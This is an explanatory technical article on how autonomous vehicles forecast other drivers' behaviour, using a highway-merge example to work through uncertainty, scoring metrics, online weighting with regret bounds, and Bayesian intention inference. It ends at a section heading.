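# How autonomous vehicles predict other vehicles' actions with weights, probabilities and rewards

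## The forecasting problem and a merging example

In autonomous driving, motion prediction forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. It comes between perception, which detects and tracks the surrounding vehicles, and planning, which chooses a path for the ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle making the forecast). A planner that used only the other cars' current positions could steer the ego vehicle into places they are about to occupy.

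*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task as predicting the future trajectories of the vehicles in a scene from their past trajectories and a map of the road. A trajectory here means a vehicle's positions and speeds over a stretch of time, and the horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Two public benchmarks give an idea of the usual range. In the Waymo Open Dataset, forecasters receive 1 second of history and predict the next 8 seconds, while in Argoverse 2 they receive 5 seconds and predict the next 6, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025). A forecaster typically returns six trajectories per vehicle, each with a confidence score (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*).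 Some forecasters return a coarser prediction in the form of a named action, such as changing lanes or giving way.

### A merge with two outcomes

The ego vehicle is on a highway ramp and wants to merge ahead of car B, which is in the lane that the ramp joins. B's driver will either yield, braking to open a gap, or hold speed, in which case the ego vehicle has to merge behind B. *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* (2019) describes earlier research that treats ramp merging as the problem of inferring whether the other driver will yield.

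Before B does anything informative, the ego vehicle's software sets the probability that B will yield at 0.3. It predicts B's motion for two cases, "yield", in which B brakes at 1.0 m/s², and "hold", in which B does not brake. If B's braking stayed constant in each case, the distance between the two predicted positions would grow with the square of time, from 0.5 m after one second to 2 m after two and 8 m after four. The two cases are therefore hard to tell apart at first, and the ego vehicle may reach the end of the ramp before the difference is clear.

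The ego vehicle then observes B braking at 0.8 m/s², and at 1.4 m/s² in the next observation. Both values are closer to "yield" than to "hold", but neither matches "yield" exactly, and the second is harder braking than either candidate predicts.

### Why the future stays uncertain

Even if sensors measured B's position and speed without error, the outcome would remain uncertain because they cannot measure the driver's intention. Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey calls this intention uncertainty and distinguishes it from motion uncertainty, the variation in how people carry out a manoeuvre once they have chosen it. For example, two drivers who both intend to let the ego vehicle in may brake at different rates, one at 0.8 and the other at 1.4. The survey classifies both types of uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning they come from randomness that would remain even with a fully informed and perfectly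 trained model.

B's driver is also watching the ego vehicle. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which two road users interact when their behaviour reflects the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time, as in this merge. Each driver acts on a guess about the other and revises it as the other moves. B may brake if the ego vehicle speeds up early, or close the gap if it hesitates. B's action therefore depends partly on what the ego vehicle does, so a forecast that ignores the ego vehicle's plan is incomplete.

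The jump from 0.8 to 1.4 could be a real change in braking, or it could be measurement noise, such as an error in the tracking software, which a better sensor would reduce. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge. It arises when the training data are sparse, when the inputs omit something important, or when the model is too small to learn the pattern. The 2025 survey gives the example of a construction site whose layout was not in the training data. More and better data reduce this uncertainty. Some forecasters estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately and add them. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) writes the total covariance of a forecast, a measure of its spread, as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic covariance.

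Researchers classify hidden intentions differently. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that treat another driver's cooperativeness as epistemic uncertainty, because the ego vehicle can learn about it. When the ego vehicle inches forward during a merge, the other driver's reaction shows whether they will yield. Researchers disagree mostly because they have different sources of information in mind, since watching a particular driver for a second or two may reveal an intention that no amount of recorded traffic could reveal in advance.

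### Forms of forecast

Predicting only one trajectory per vehicle works badly in the merge. With a 0.3 chance that B yields, the single prediction with the lowest expected squared error has B braking at 0.3 m/s². After four seconds, this puts B 2.4 m behind where it would be if it held its speed and 5.6 m ahead of where it would be if it yielded, so the prediction matches neither outcome. Forecasters therefore output several distinct futures, called modes, such as yielding and holding speed, usually with a probability for each.

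A forecast can also be marginal, covering one vehicle alone, or joint, covering several together. The 0.3 for car B is marginal because it doesn't depend on what the ego vehicle does next. Konstantinidis and colleagues illustrate the need for joint forecasts with two cars approaching an intersection. Driving straight through is a plausible marginal forecast for each car, but they would collide if both did it. One simple remedy is to combine the marginal modes and rank the combinations by the product of their confidence scores. However, the number of combinations grows quickly (six modes for each of ten vehicles give about 60 million), so the software has to search them selectively. Multiplying the scores also treats the vehicles as independent, so a colliding pair can still rank high.

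A conditional forecast predicts what one vehicle will do if another takes a particular action. In an example from *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the model predicts that the other car will pass first if the ego vehicle plans to yield, and that it will yield if the ego vehicle plans to go. The forecast therefore depends on the plan, while the plan also depends on the forecast. Planners commonly handle this circular dependence by making a separate forecast for each of several candidate plans, so they can compare the other car's predicted responses.

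Conditional forecasts can show other vehicles reacting too little to the ego vehicle, or too much. The same 2022 work reports scenes in which the other vehicles failed to react to the ego vehicle's plan, and some plans ended in predicted collisions. Mustafa and colleagues warn that if the ego vehicle always acts and the others always respond, the planner relies on them to get out of the way and drives too aggressively. Ignoring the ego vehicle's influence altogether leads to what roboticists call the frozen robot problem, where the vehicle finds no safe gap in dense traffic because it doesn't account for others making room.

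### Distance errors and the constant-velocity baseline

The most common measures of forecast error are average displacement error, which is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the horizon, and final displacement error, which is the distance between them at the end of the horizon.

Researchers often compare their forecasters with a constant-velocity baseline, which assumes that a vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. The baseline needs no training, and for car B it is the same as the "hold" candidate. If B brakes steadily at 1.0 m/s², the baseline's predicted position is off by 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 m after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, an average error of 3.75 m and a final error of 8 m.

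Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019) published a reproducible kinematic baseline in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, because earlier papers had described theirs too briefly to reproduce. On NGSIM, a set of recordings from two American highways, its root-mean-square error is 0.76 m at one second and 6.70 m at five, according to the comparison in *DiPA* by Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues (2022). Their own learned forecaster reaches 0.46 m and 3.43 m, which roughly halves the error at five seconds but reduces it by only 30 cm at one second. Chao, Haß and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in city traffic in *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections*. Simple motion models did well at one second but fell behind at longer horizons.

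The baseline can look better than it is. *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning* (2023) reports that it beat one of the learned models on highway data, and attributes this to highway drivers mostly keeping their speed. Because most of such data is uneventful, a low average error is weak evidence that the baseline predicts merges well, when the assumption of constant speed can fail.

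### Scoring several modes and their probabilities

When a forecast has several modes, benchmarks often score only the one that came closest to what happened. This is called best-of-k error, where k is the number of modes; minADE and minFDE are its versions for average and final displacement. A related measure, the miss rate, is the share of cases in which no mode ended within a set distance of the true final position, often 2 m. These measures show whether the forecast included the right future, regardless of the probability the forecaster gave it.

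Suppose drivers in B's position yield in 30 of every 100 merges, and compare two forecasters that each predict one yielding and one holding trajectory. The matched forecaster gives yielding its true probability, 0.3, and the closer of its two trajectories always ends 1.0 m from where the vehicle actually ends up. The skewed forecaster gives yielding a probability of 0.9, but its closer trajectory always ends 0.5 m from where the vehicle ends up.

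| Average score (lower is better) | Matched forecaster | Skewed forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-two final error | 1.00 m | 0.50 m |
| Brier-minFDE | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the manoeuvre | 0.61 | 1.64 |

The skewed forecaster scores far better on best-of-two error. However, a planner that relied on it would pull out in front of B on a forecast 90% chance of being let in, when B would actually hold speed 70% of the time. Brier-minFDE, the main measure on Argoverse 2, penalises poor probabilities by adding (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability given to the closest mode. In this example, the penalty is too small to offset the skewed forecaster's half-metre advantage in precision.

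Knittel and colleagues point out that a forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and add unrealistic modes without affecting its best-of-k score. A planner may then brake hard to avoid one of them. The probabilities in current systems are not reliably informative either. In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that representative forecasters often give low probability to common and correct futures, or quite different probabilities to similar ones.

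Likelihood does test the probabilities. It is the probability, or for continuous positions the probability density, that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Researchers usually report its negative logarithm, so that lower is better. In the table only the choice of manoeuvre counts, and the skewed forecaster pays −ln 0.1, about 2.3, each time B holds speed. For positions, a common method spreads each mode into a bell curve around its trajectory and adds up the curves in proportion to their probabilities:

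NLL = −ln [ p₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + pₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) ]

Here x is the true position, and N is a normal density with centre μ and covariance C. Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best by reporting the true distribution, as *MoveBench* (2026) explains for animal movement. However, a few easy cases can dominate the average, because for something like a parked car the forecaster can shrink the bell curve almost to a point and get an extremely good score. Knittel and colleagues cap the density for this reason.

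Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, the other driver should yield in about 30% of the merges where the software assigns yielding a probability of 0.3. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30% of drivers yielded, software that assigned 0.3 at every merge, whatever the other car was doing, would be calibrated, but its forecasts would not distinguish drivers who were likely to yield from those who were not.

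These measures are usually computed on recorded traffic, where the other cars move as they did in the recording, whatever the forecast. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle uses its forecasts to drive, and its driving affects what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closed-loop score used by Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark of 220 short routes. For each route, the percentage completed is multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, and the results are averaged over all routes. The factor is 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and, under one version of the rules, 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under that version, an ego vehicle that finishes its route after one collision with a car scores 60, while one that finishes without a collision but gets two slow-driving penalties scores 49.

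### Three approaches

Weighting methods run several candidate predictions in parallel and give more weight to those that have recently been accurate. A weight is a non-negative number that sets how much a candidate counts, and it isn't necessarily the probability that the candidate is correct.

Probabilistic methods estimate how likely each intention or trajectory is, given what the driver has done so far. Some start with an initial probability, such as 0.3, and update it using Bayes' rule with each new observation. Others train a neural network to output the probabilities directly.

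Reward-based methods assume that the driver has goals and represent them as a reward, a number that scores outcomes on factors such as progress, safety and comfort. Engineers define the reward by hand or estimate it from observed driving, then predict actions that would earn a high reward.

A weight measures how well a candidate trajectory has matched car B's braking so far, a probability estimates how likely its driver is to yield, and a reward describes what the driver would gain by yielding. Because these quantities differ, a designer can combine them, for instance by using a reward to generate the candidate trajectories and then estimating a probability for each.

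## Weighting candidate predictions by their past errors

Weighting methods favour candidate predictions that have recently been accurate. Researchers also use weights for other purposes in forecasting, and some of those weights do not depend on a candidate's past accuracy.

### What a weight can measure

A weight on a predictor ranks it against other predictors. A weight on a neighbouring vehicle sets how much that vehicle affects the ego vehicle's decision, and a weight on a training error sets how strongly that error changes the model.

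An interactivity score measures how much the ego vehicle's presence changes another vehicle's predicted trajectory. Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, forecast each nearby vehicle's trajectory twice, once with the ego vehicle in the scene and once without it. The score is the sum of the squared distances between the two forecasts at each time step. Suppose car B would hold its speed if the ramp were empty but brakes at 1.0 m/s² when the ego vehicle is there. With one position per second for four seconds, its score is 0.5² + 2² + 4.5² + 8² = 88.5 m². A car that has already passed the ramp scores close to zero because it would drive the same way in both cases.

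The driving policy receives these scores as an input, and training multiplies each vehicle's squared forecast error by its score. In simulated left turns at an intersection, this worked better than counting all errors equally. Li and colleagues prefer the scores to a neural network's learned attention weights, which can be small for an important vehicle and large for an irrelevant one. However, if the model wrongly predicts that B will not react, the two forecasts are nearly identical and B's score is close to zero, so training largely ignores the error that most needs correcting.

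An interactivity score of 88.5 indicates that B matters, but not whether "yield" or "hold" is the better forecast. Determining that requires assigning a weight to each candidate prediction.

### The exponential update

After each observation, the software gives every candidate a loss, a number that is larger the worse its prediction was. The new weights should favour candidates with low losses without discarding what earlier observations showed. One way to balance these aims is to choose the new weights w′ that minimise

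Σ w′ᵢ lossᵢ + (1/η) Σ w′ᵢ ln(w′ᵢ / wᵢ)

The first sum is the weighted average loss. The second measures how far the new weights have moved from the old weights w, and the rate η sets how cheap it is to move. At the minimum, lossᵢ + (1/η) ln(w′ᵢ / wᵢ) has the same value for every candidate, which gives

w′ᵢ = wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators and makes the new weights add up to 1.

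In the merge, the loss is the absolute error in B's predicted braking, in m/s², and the rate is 2. The starting weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

| Step | Yield | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Loss when B brakes at 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight × exp(−2 × loss) | 0.201 | 0.141 |
| New weight | 0.587 | 0.413 |
| Loss when B brakes at 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Weight × exp(−2 × loss) | 0.264 | 0.025 |
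| New weight | 0.913 | 0.087 |

The final weight of 0.913 depends on the chosen loss and rate, which have nothing to do with B's driver, so it is not the chance that B will yield. With a rate of 0.5, the same two observations would give 0.488, and with squared instead of absolute error at rate 2, they would give 0.981. With one particular loss and rate, however, the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

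### Regret and its guarantee

A weighting method is usually measured by its regret, its total loss minus the total loss of the best single candidate in hindsight. In the standard setting, the method's loss in each round is the average of the candidates' losses, weighted by the weights from before that round's observation. In the merge, this loss is 0.62 in the first round and 0.81 in the second, for a total of 1.43. The best candidate, "yield", has a total loss of 0.6, so the regret is 0.83.

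If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The method then does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed candidate, as Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning*, explain. The exponential update achieves this, and the proof is short. If the candidates' losses in any one round differ by at most 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that ln Z is at most −η times the method's loss, plus η²/8. The product of all the Zs is also at least the best candidate's starting weight w₁ times exp(−η × its total loss). Combining the two over T rounds gives

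regret ≤ ln(1/w₁)/η + ηT/8

In the merge, the two candidates predict braking of 0 and 1.0, so their absolute errors differ by at most 1.0 and the condition holds. The bound is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and the actual regret of 0.83 is below it.

With a fixed rate the last term keeps growing in proportion to T, so longer runs need a lower rate. If N candidates start with equal weights and the designer knows T in advance, the best rate brings the bound down to √(T ln N / 2). For two candidates that is 5.9 over 100 rounds and 59 over 10,000, so the regret per round falls from 0.059 to 0.0059. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, note that no method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the losses arise, so it holds even if B's driver behaves erratically. It does have other premises:

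- The losses are bounded. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) shows that when losses are occasionally enormous, a term for the largest loss, which analysts usually treat as minor, can dominate the regret bound.
- The software learns every candidate's loss after each round, including those of candidates with almost no weight. It therefore has to keep running all of them.
- The comparison is with one candidate for the whole period, even if another became better halfway through.
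- The method's loss is no more than the weighted average of the candidates' losses.
- For the comparison to mean much, the losses must not depend on what the ego vehicle does with the forecast.

### Combining predictors from different cities

The candidates can also be complete forecasting models. *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models trained in different cities, since a model trained on one city's traffic may do badly in another's. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) describes an earlier system that mixed a learned predictor and a rule-based one according to their recent performance.

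Tong and colleagues trained three models with the same neural-network design on driving data from Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas. Each model predicts several modes, with a probability and a spread for each. The fourth candidate is a rule-based predictor that builds a tree of possible manoeuvres and scores each branch against a ranked list of rules. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. Making progress and following the lane come last.

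Tong and colleagues name nuScenes as their training data in the abstract, but nuPlan, a different dataset, in their description of the experiments. They almost certainly used nuPlan. The names of the test files begin with "nuplan", and the data came from four cities, while nuScenes covers only two, according to a comparison of datasets in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, 2021).

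They tried two losses. The probability loss is the negative of the probability density that a model gave to the vehicle's actual next position and heading. It is linear in the weights, so the regret guarantee applies once the losses are bounded. The displacement loss is the distance from the actual next position to the closest of the mixture's ten highest-weighted modes. This loss is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The rule-based predictor gives no spread for its trajectories, so it could be tested only with the displacement loss.

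#### Why the exponential update was too slow

Tong and colleagues first tried the exponential update with a rate of √(ln N / t) at step t, known as exponentiated gradient. On Las Vegas data, where they expected the Las Vegas model to perform best, the weights changed too slowly to be practical. Another method, Squint, converged about 25 times faster.

The way they bound the losses may be part of the reason. The software divides each density by the largest it has seen so far, so the divisor never decreases. After one extremely confident and correct forecast, perhaps for a parked car, all later differences between the models become small. Because the learning rate falls over time, small differences then take many rounds to change the weights. If one of two candidates is better by 0.02 in every round, exponentiated gradient needs about 76,000 rounds to give it 99% of the weight, and four times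 as many if the difference is halved.

Squint, which Koolen and van Erven introduced, keeps two running totals for each candidate. R adds up the mixture's loss minus the candidate's loss, so it is positive when the candidate has done better than the mixture. V adds up the squares of the same differences. The weights are then

wᵢ ∝ starting weightᵢ × ∫ exp(ηRᵢ − η²Vᵢ) dη, for η from 0 to ½

The integral covers a whole range of rates, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. When a candidate is consistently better, the high rates contribute most and its weight rises quickly. The V term slows that rise for a candidate whose lead comes from a few large swings. With the same steady advantage of 0.02, a candidate's weight in Squint takes a little over 3,000 rounds to reach 99%, and halving the advantage only doubles that number.

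Squint's regret bound depends on V instead of the number of rounds. Luo (2026), in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, gives it in a form that, for the best of N candidates with equal starting weights, becomes

regret ≤ √(2V) × (1 + √(2 ln(N(½ + ln(T+1))))) + 5 ln(1 + N(1 + 2 ln(T+1)))

For four candidates over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 38 if the best candidate's V is 10, compared with 83 for the exponential update with the best fixed rate. If V reached its maximum of 10,000, the bound would be much worse, at 546. Koolen and van Erven point out that V stops growing once nearly all the weight is on one clearly better candidate, which is the situation Squint is designed for.

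Squint adapts slowly within a single merge. Two observations of B braking raise the weight on yielding from 0.3 to only 0.33 and then 0.38, because Squint's learning rates can't exceed ½. The 25-fold gain is relative to a cautious schedule on a long run of data. With a hand-picked rate of 2, the weights adjust to one driver much faster, but they also react more to a noisy measurement.

#### Results on Pittsburgh and Lyft data

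Tong and colleagues tested the mixture on data from Pittsburgh, which none of the three models had been trained on, and on a separate dataset from Lyft. They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them, so the table describes the outcomes in words.

| Test data and loss | Where the weight went | How the mixture did |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, probability | Boston model | Better than each single model on likelihood and average error, and close to a model trained on Pittsburgh |
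| Pittsburgh, displacement | No stable choice among the three learned models | Better than each single model on average error; slightly worse than the Boston and Singapore models on likelihood |
| Lyft, probability | Las Vegas model | Close to the Las Vegas model |
| Lyft, displacement | Rule-based predictor | Kept working when the learned models did poorly |
| Four cities in turn, probability | Best model in each city | Close to the best single model throughout |
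| Four cities in turn, displacement | No clear pattern | Close to the best throughout |

The average error here is minADE, calculated over the mixture's ten highest-weighted modes. A mixture can have a lower minADE than all of its members because its closest mode can come from any of them.

The results support using the method to choose among models in an unfamiliar city, but they are weaker evidence for using it in merges. Both losses score only the next position, while a planner needs the forecast to be right several seconds ahead. After one second, the "yield" and "hold" predictions are only half a metre apart. Scoring the whole trajectory would mean waiting until the forecast period ended, and the merge might be over by then.

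A related problem appeared in a Pittsburgh test, where the rule-based predictor received most of the weight even though its average final error was high. Tong and colleagues explain that this predictor usually picks the correct lane and does well, but makes very large errors when it picks the wrong one. A loss based on the next position would also leave out much of this error, because a car changing lanes has barely moved sideways by the next observation.

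### When no candidate is right

The weights always add up to 1, so one candidate can have nearly all the weight and still be wrong. Suppose B brakes at 3.0 m/s². The losses are 2.0 for "yield" and 3.0 for "hold", a difference of 1.0. The difference would also be 1.0 if B braked at 1.0 m/s², as "yield" predicts. Because the update depends only on differences between losses, the weights change by the same amount in both cases. A planner using only the weights could not distinguish a perfect forecast from one that was off by 2.0 m/s².

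The sum Z falls when every candidate predicts badly, so the software can monitor Z, or the losses themselves, and drive more cautiously when none of the forecasts fits.

Another remedy is to include a candidate that is less likely to fail in unfamiliar traffic. In the Lyft tests, the learned models did poorly and the rule-based predictor did well. The probability loss excluded the rule-based predictor, and the weight moved to the Las Vegas model, the best of the remaining candidates. Regret compares the mixture only with the candidates in the set, so it would not reveal that all of them did poorly.

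### When the best candidate has just changed

A driver may start to let the ego vehicle in and then change their mind. After the two observations in the table, the weight on yielding is 0.913. If B then releases the brake completely, "yield" has a loss of 1.0 and "hold" has a loss of 0 at each new observation, so the weight on yielding falls to 0.587 after the first and 0.161 after the second. These two new observations reverse the forecast because there was little earlier evidence for yielding.

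If B had braked steadily at 1.0 for another 20 observations before releasing the brake, "hold" would take 22 observations to regain the larger weight. At ten observations per second, that is more than two seconds, during which B could close the gap.

Discounting reduces the influence of old losses. If the software multiplies the running totals by 0.9 before adding each new loss, "hold" regains the larger weight after six observations instead of 22. Tong and colleagues do the same with Squint, multiplying R by a factor λ and V by λ² at each step. They ran the models on Las Vegas, Boston, Singapore and Pittsburgh in turn, switching cities at roughly 25,000, 60,000 and 130,000 steps. With the probability loss, the weight moved quickly to the best model after each switch, although the software had no information about when the city changed. Their λ of 0.9999 gives a memory of about 10,000 steps,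 which is suitable for adapting to a new city but far too long for responding to a driver who changes their mind during a merge.

The Share method gives a small part of the total weight back to all the candidates after each update. If the weight of "hold" never falls below 0.005, it can overtake "yield" after three observations at rate 2, but a few bad measurements can also reverse the forecast. Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, study general online decision problems and compare their method with the best sequence of candidates that switches at most k times. Their regret bound grows with k, so the guarantee weakens as the best candidate changes more often. They also consider software that can run only one candidate at a time. Such software has to spend some rounds testing candidates that may be worse, which is hard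 to justify during a merge.

The software can also choose a predictor before any errors appear. In *SceneSelect*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) group scenes into five types by speed, crowding and interaction, and run only the predictor that had the lowest average error on the current scene's type. The choice can change as soon as the scene does. They report an average improvement of 10.5% over strong single models and ensembles, but they tested it on pedestrians, other outdoor traffic filmed by drones, and basketball players. A scene type also would not show whether a particular driver had just changed their mind.

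### Averaging two modes

Taking a weighted average of the candidate paths can produce a path that no driver would take. Suppose vehicle B is approaching an exit. One candidate path stays in the lane, and the other takes the exit, ending 6 m to the right of the first. With equal weights, the average path ends 3 m to the right of the first, on the barrier between the two roads.

Common error measures can favor an impossible average path. If B stays in its lane, the average path has a squared error of 9 m². The two candidates have squared errors of 0 and 36 m², which have a weighted average of 18 m². The impossible path therefore has a lower error than the candidates do on average, and the regret guarantee still holds.

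Averaging predictions is reasonable when a value between them is plausible, as it is for traffic levels. *Less is More* (2025) describes a traffic forecasting system that outputs the weighted sum of its models' predictions. For trajectories, Tong and colleagues keep every mode of every model separate and multiply each mode's probability by its model's weight. A mode with probability 0.5 from a model with weight 0.6 has probability 0.3 in the mixture. In the merge, the planner would receive both "yield" at 0.913 and "hold" at 0.087, and could check that its plan would still be safe if B held its speed.

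Keeping the modes separate creates a smaller problem. Several models may predict almost the same yielding trajectory. If the software keeps only the ten highest-weighted modes, these near-duplicates can displace a rarer mode that matters for safety.

### When B reacts to the ego vehicle

Suppose the initial weight of 0.3 on yielding leads the ego vehicle to wait. B has no reason to brake and holds its speed. "Yield" now has a loss of 1.0 and "hold" has none, so the weight on yielding falls to 0.055, then 0.008. The ego vehicle keeps waiting, and "hold" remains correct. B might have yielded if the ego vehicle had sped up early, but the losses don't reflect that.

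Ordinary regret misses this because it treats the observed losses as fixed when determining which candidate would have done best. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather, with settings such as the stock market, where others react. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret for the second kind of setting. Policy regret compares the loss from the actions taken with the loss that another course of action would have produced, given how the other side would have reacted to it.

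Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an opponent that can remember every earlier move. In their proof, the opponent's behaviour always depends on the learner's first move. If that move was wrong, the learner suffers a high loss in every later round, whatever it does. Ordinary regret is zero here, since no later choice would have helped. A driver who permanently closes a gap after the ego vehicle hesitates once would have much the same effect.

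A guarantee is possible if the other side remembers only a limited number of rounds. The learner repeats one action for a block of rounds longer than that memory, then judges the action by its average loss over the block. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory, meaning that the other side's response settles once the learner has kept to one policy for long enough. However, a merge rarely allows such experiments, because the ego vehicle usually meets B's driver once and sees B's response only to the plan it carried out.

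## Inferring a driver's intention with Bayes' rule

The weight of 0.913 on "yield" measures how well one prediction has fitted car B's braking. To estimate the chance that B's driver will yield, the software also needs models of how drivers brake when they yield and how they behave when they hold their speed. Bayes' rule combines these models with a starting probability to give the probability that the driver intends to yield.

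### Intentions and the actions that reveal them

An intention is a hidden cause of what a driver does over the next few seconds. It can be a manoeuvre such as yielding, a goal such as reaching an exit, or a driving style such as caution. The ego vehicle observes only actions, and the same action can have several causes. B might brake at 0.8 m/s² to let the ego vehicle in, or because a truck ahead has slowed down.

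Designers choose different things to infer. The software in *HyPlan* (2025) observes only positions and infers hidden quantities that include each road user's goal. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) infer which of two styles a driver has. When the ego vehicle tries to merge, a cautious driver aims to go slower than it and opens a gap, while an aggressive driver aims to go faster and closes the gap. A driver can abandon a manoeuvre within a second, but a style probably lasts for the whole encounter, so evidence about it can build up for longer.

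### Updating a belief

A belief is a set of probabilities, one for each intention, that add up to 1. After each observed action, Bayes' rule changes it to

P(intention | action) = P(action | intention) × P(intention) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all the intentions. P(action | intention) is the likelihood, which says how probable the observed action would be if the driver had that intention.

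Suppose yielding drivers brake at 1.0 m/s² on average and holding drivers at 0. Observed braking is normally distributed around each average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² that covers sensor error and differences in how people brake.

| Step | Yield | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Likelihood of braking at 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.222 |
| New belief | 0.587 | 0.413 |
| Likelihood of braking at 1.4 | 0.579 | 0.016 |
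| New belief | 0.981 | 0.019 |

The update depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods. The first observation is 3.3 times as likely from a yielding driver as from a holding one, and the second is 37 times as likely.

With normally distributed noise, this calculation is the same as the exponential weight update with squared error and a rate of 2. The rate can no longer be chosen freely, because it equals 1 divided by twice the noise variance. If the standard deviation were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the rate would be 0.5, and the belief in yielding would rise to only 0.587 after both observations.

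The likelihood can also depend on what the ego vehicle is doing. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a driver reacts to the ego vehicle only when it is within a certain area ahead. Outside that area, cautious and aggressive drivers behave the same way, so their actions do not change the belief. Simple weights, by contrast, shift towards "hold" while the ego vehicle waits.

A vehicle's appearance, as well as its motion, can be evidence of its driver's intention. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) simulates an encounter in which an approaching car may turn left or go straight, but a truck always goes straight. A model that also received images could recognise the truck and infer its intention early, so the ego vehicle avoided unnecessary steering.

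### The interacting multiple model filter

In the example, the driver's intention stays fixed and the software measures braking directly. In practice, drivers change their minds, and the software has to estimate speed and acceleration from noisy measurements. The interacting multiple model filter handles both problems. It runs several Kalman filters in parallel, each of which predicts a vehicle's motion under one model and corrects the prediction with the latest measurement.

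Zhang, Zeinali and Schildbach (2023), in *Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, use six models for highway driving. In each, the driver either keeps to a preferred speed or keeps a distance from the car in front, and aims for one of three lanes. At every time step, the filter goes through the following cycle:

1. **Mix the estimates.** The driver may have switched modes since the last step, so each filter starts from a blend of all the filters' estimates. If the belief in yielding is 0.587 and the chance of switching is 0.005, the "yield" filter starts from 99.6% of its own estimate and 0.4% of the "hold" filter's.
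2. **Run the filters.** Each filter predicts the vehicle's new state using its own motion model and corrects the prediction with the measurement.
3. **Score the models.** The difference between the measurement and each prediction gives a likelihood. A given error counts less against a model whose prediction was uncertain.
4. **Update the mode probabilities.** The software multiplies each likelihood by the probability of that mode after a possible switch, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
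5. **Predict.** Each model runs forward over the horizon, producing one trajectory per mode with its probability.

The filter also averages the models' estimates of the vehicle's current state. This is reasonable, unlike averaging possible futures, because the vehicle has only one current state.

#### What the switching matrix assumes

The switching matrix contains the probability of moving from each mode to every other mode between two time steps. Adding a 0.005 chance of switching hardly affects the merge example, where the two updates now give 0.590 and 0.981. It matters much more when B releases the brake after yielding for a long time. As with the Share method, "hold" then becomes more probable than "yield" after three observations instead of 22.

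A fixed matrix assumes that the chance of switching depends only on the current mode, not on how long the driver has been yielding or whether the gap has just closed. The matrix must also suit the time step. At ten observations per second, a 0.005 chance of switching means an intention lasts 20 seconds on average, but at one observation per second it would mean 200 seconds.

The filter is still in use. *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track vehicles with four models: constant velocity, constant acceleration, turning and standing still. The paper points out that the classical mode probabilities ignore the scene and the pattern of recent errors, so its tracker multiplies each probability by the output of a small neural network, which can favour the turning model near an intersection.

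#### Adding the surrounding vehicles

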